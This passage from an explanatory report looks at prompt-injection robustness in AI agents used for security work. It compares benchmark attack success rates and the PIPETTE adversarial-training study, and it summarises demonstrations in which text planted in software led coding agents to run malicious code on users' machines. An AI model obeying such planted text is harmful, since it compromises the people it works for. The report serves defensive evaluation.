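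A better way to measure misses is to slip records of known attacks into the queue and count how many the AI sorter closes. The same records could also show how often analysts accept a wrong verdict, particularly if some analysts see the AI's conclusion first and others see only the evidence.

### Training models to resist prompt injection

Developers also try to make the models themselves harder to hijack. They use an automated attacker to search for injections that work, then train the model to ignore them and finish the user's task.

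Recent models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier quotes. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.6% of cases against Claude Mythos 5, 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did less than one percentage point better than GPT-5.5. For adaptive attacks against coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) cites success rates from Anthropic's June system card, which were 0.41% for Anthropic's newest models at the time and 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

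A newer model can also be worse in one respect. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 resists text in web pages and tool results better than before, but is more vulnerable to text that users paste in. This matters to security teams because analysts may well paste a suspicious email or part of a log into a chat to ask what it means.

A very low attack success rate sometimes means that a test has become too easy. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's April system card, reports that attacks on Mythos Preview had a success rate near zero on an older Gray Swan benchmark, even with 100 attempts. Attacks on its successor, Mythos 5, had a 2.6% success rate with 15 attempts on the benchmark Schneier quotes. The attacks were different, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Mythos 5 is weaker.

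System cards measure finished models, so they can't show how much of an improvement came from training on attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that training directly. It used two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful injections against two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen, PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282.

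The researchers trained each model on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker, while supervised training has it imitate recorded correct actions. They then tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 new tasks. The table shows the success rate of the most successful attack and the share of ordinary tasks each model completed with no attacker present.

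| Model and training method | Hijacked, RL-Hammer attacks | Hijacked, PISmith attacks | Clean tasks, untrained | Clean tasks, RL-Hammer attacks | Clean tasks, PISmith attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement | 27.5% | 47.5% | 61.9% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 61.9% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement | 25.0% | 27.5% | 40.2% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 40.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

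The larger collection of attacks produced the more vulnerable model in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference is large. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that the rates in that comparison, 47.5% and 27.5%, represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks. By a standard test, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The other three comparisons differ by one or two tasks. For Llama, the collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so the Llama results hardly test the effect of size.

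Training on more attacks did not make Qwen easier to hijack than it had been with no training. Zorz notes that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against an unprotected Qwen. The experiment also compares two tools rather than a small and a large sample from the same tool. It is good evidence that the number of attacks in a training set is a poor measure of the set's value, but it doesn't show that adding attacks does harm.

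He et al. think the two tools kept finding the same few strategies in different words. To test this, they had a language model describe how each attack worked, grouped the descriptions into a small set of strategies, and scored how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. The scores for both tools soon stopped rising, although the tools kept finding attacks that worked.

The PIPETTE system gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new strategy. It also changes how the model learns to defend itself, so the results can't be credited to more varied attacks alone. Attackers who made about 250 attempts per task hijacked the resulting models on between 0% and 10% of the 40 tasks. Even if no task had been hijacked, the true hijacking rate could still be 7%, because 40 tasks is a small sample. Qwen completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks after this training,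 up from 61.9%.

The older training methods reduced performance on ordinary tasks more. After supervised training, Llama completed fewer than half as many of these tasks as before. This may account for part of its apparent resistance to attacks, since an agent that gives up early can't carry out the attacker's task either.

### Can the weakness be repaired?

AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (July 2026) presented an attack on AI agents used for defence. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked coding agents to check unfamiliar software for security problems. Text planted in the software led the agents to run malicious code on the user's machine, and the agents' built-in protections did not stop it.

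ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* lists the targets as Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Both products were in modes that let them approve their own commands. The institute's policy brief gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

AI Now Institute draws a much broader conclusion. It argues that language models cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions because of their architecture, and that no change to the models will fix this. It also says human oversight is not enough, because hurried reviewers defer to the machine or tire of approving requests, but it offers no test of this claim.

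The developers' measurements contradict the strongest version of the argument, that models can't tell instructions from data at all. A model with no such ability would not resist 98% of attackers who had 15 attempts each. But the measurements don't show that models can do this dependably. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had attack success rates of only 5.5% and 5.9% on the Gray Swan benchmark, yet both were hijacked in AI Now's demonstration. Opus 5 did better on the benchmark, but SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) summarises an August attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 that reportedly worked 80% of the time.

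OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests as a meaningful risk. The same article mentions a Microsoft design called FIDES, which tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to stop untrusted material from triggering certain actions. These rules can block the actions without relying on the model to recognise which material is untrusted.

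The NCSC's position is similar. David C accepts that training, filters and markers around untrusted text can make attacks harder, but he warns against any product that claims to stop them. He also advises organisations to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

On the evidence so far, training can greatly reduce how often known kinds of attack succeed, but nobody has shown that it guarantees resistance to new ones. AI Now is right that the protections built into these products were not enough. But its claim that commonly deployed mitigations will all fail goes further than its demonstration. AI Now did not show that an attacker gains much from an agent confined to a disposable machine with no passwords and no internet access.

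AI Now advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data if its output informs security-critical decisions. This would rule out almost every defensive task that AI currently helps with, including sorting alerts on a system the AI cannot change. Whether the advice is sound depends on what a team would do without the AI. A team that has time to check only a few of its alerts, chosen at random, already misses most of the real ones. An imperfect sorter that only decides which alerts the team reads first could improve on that.
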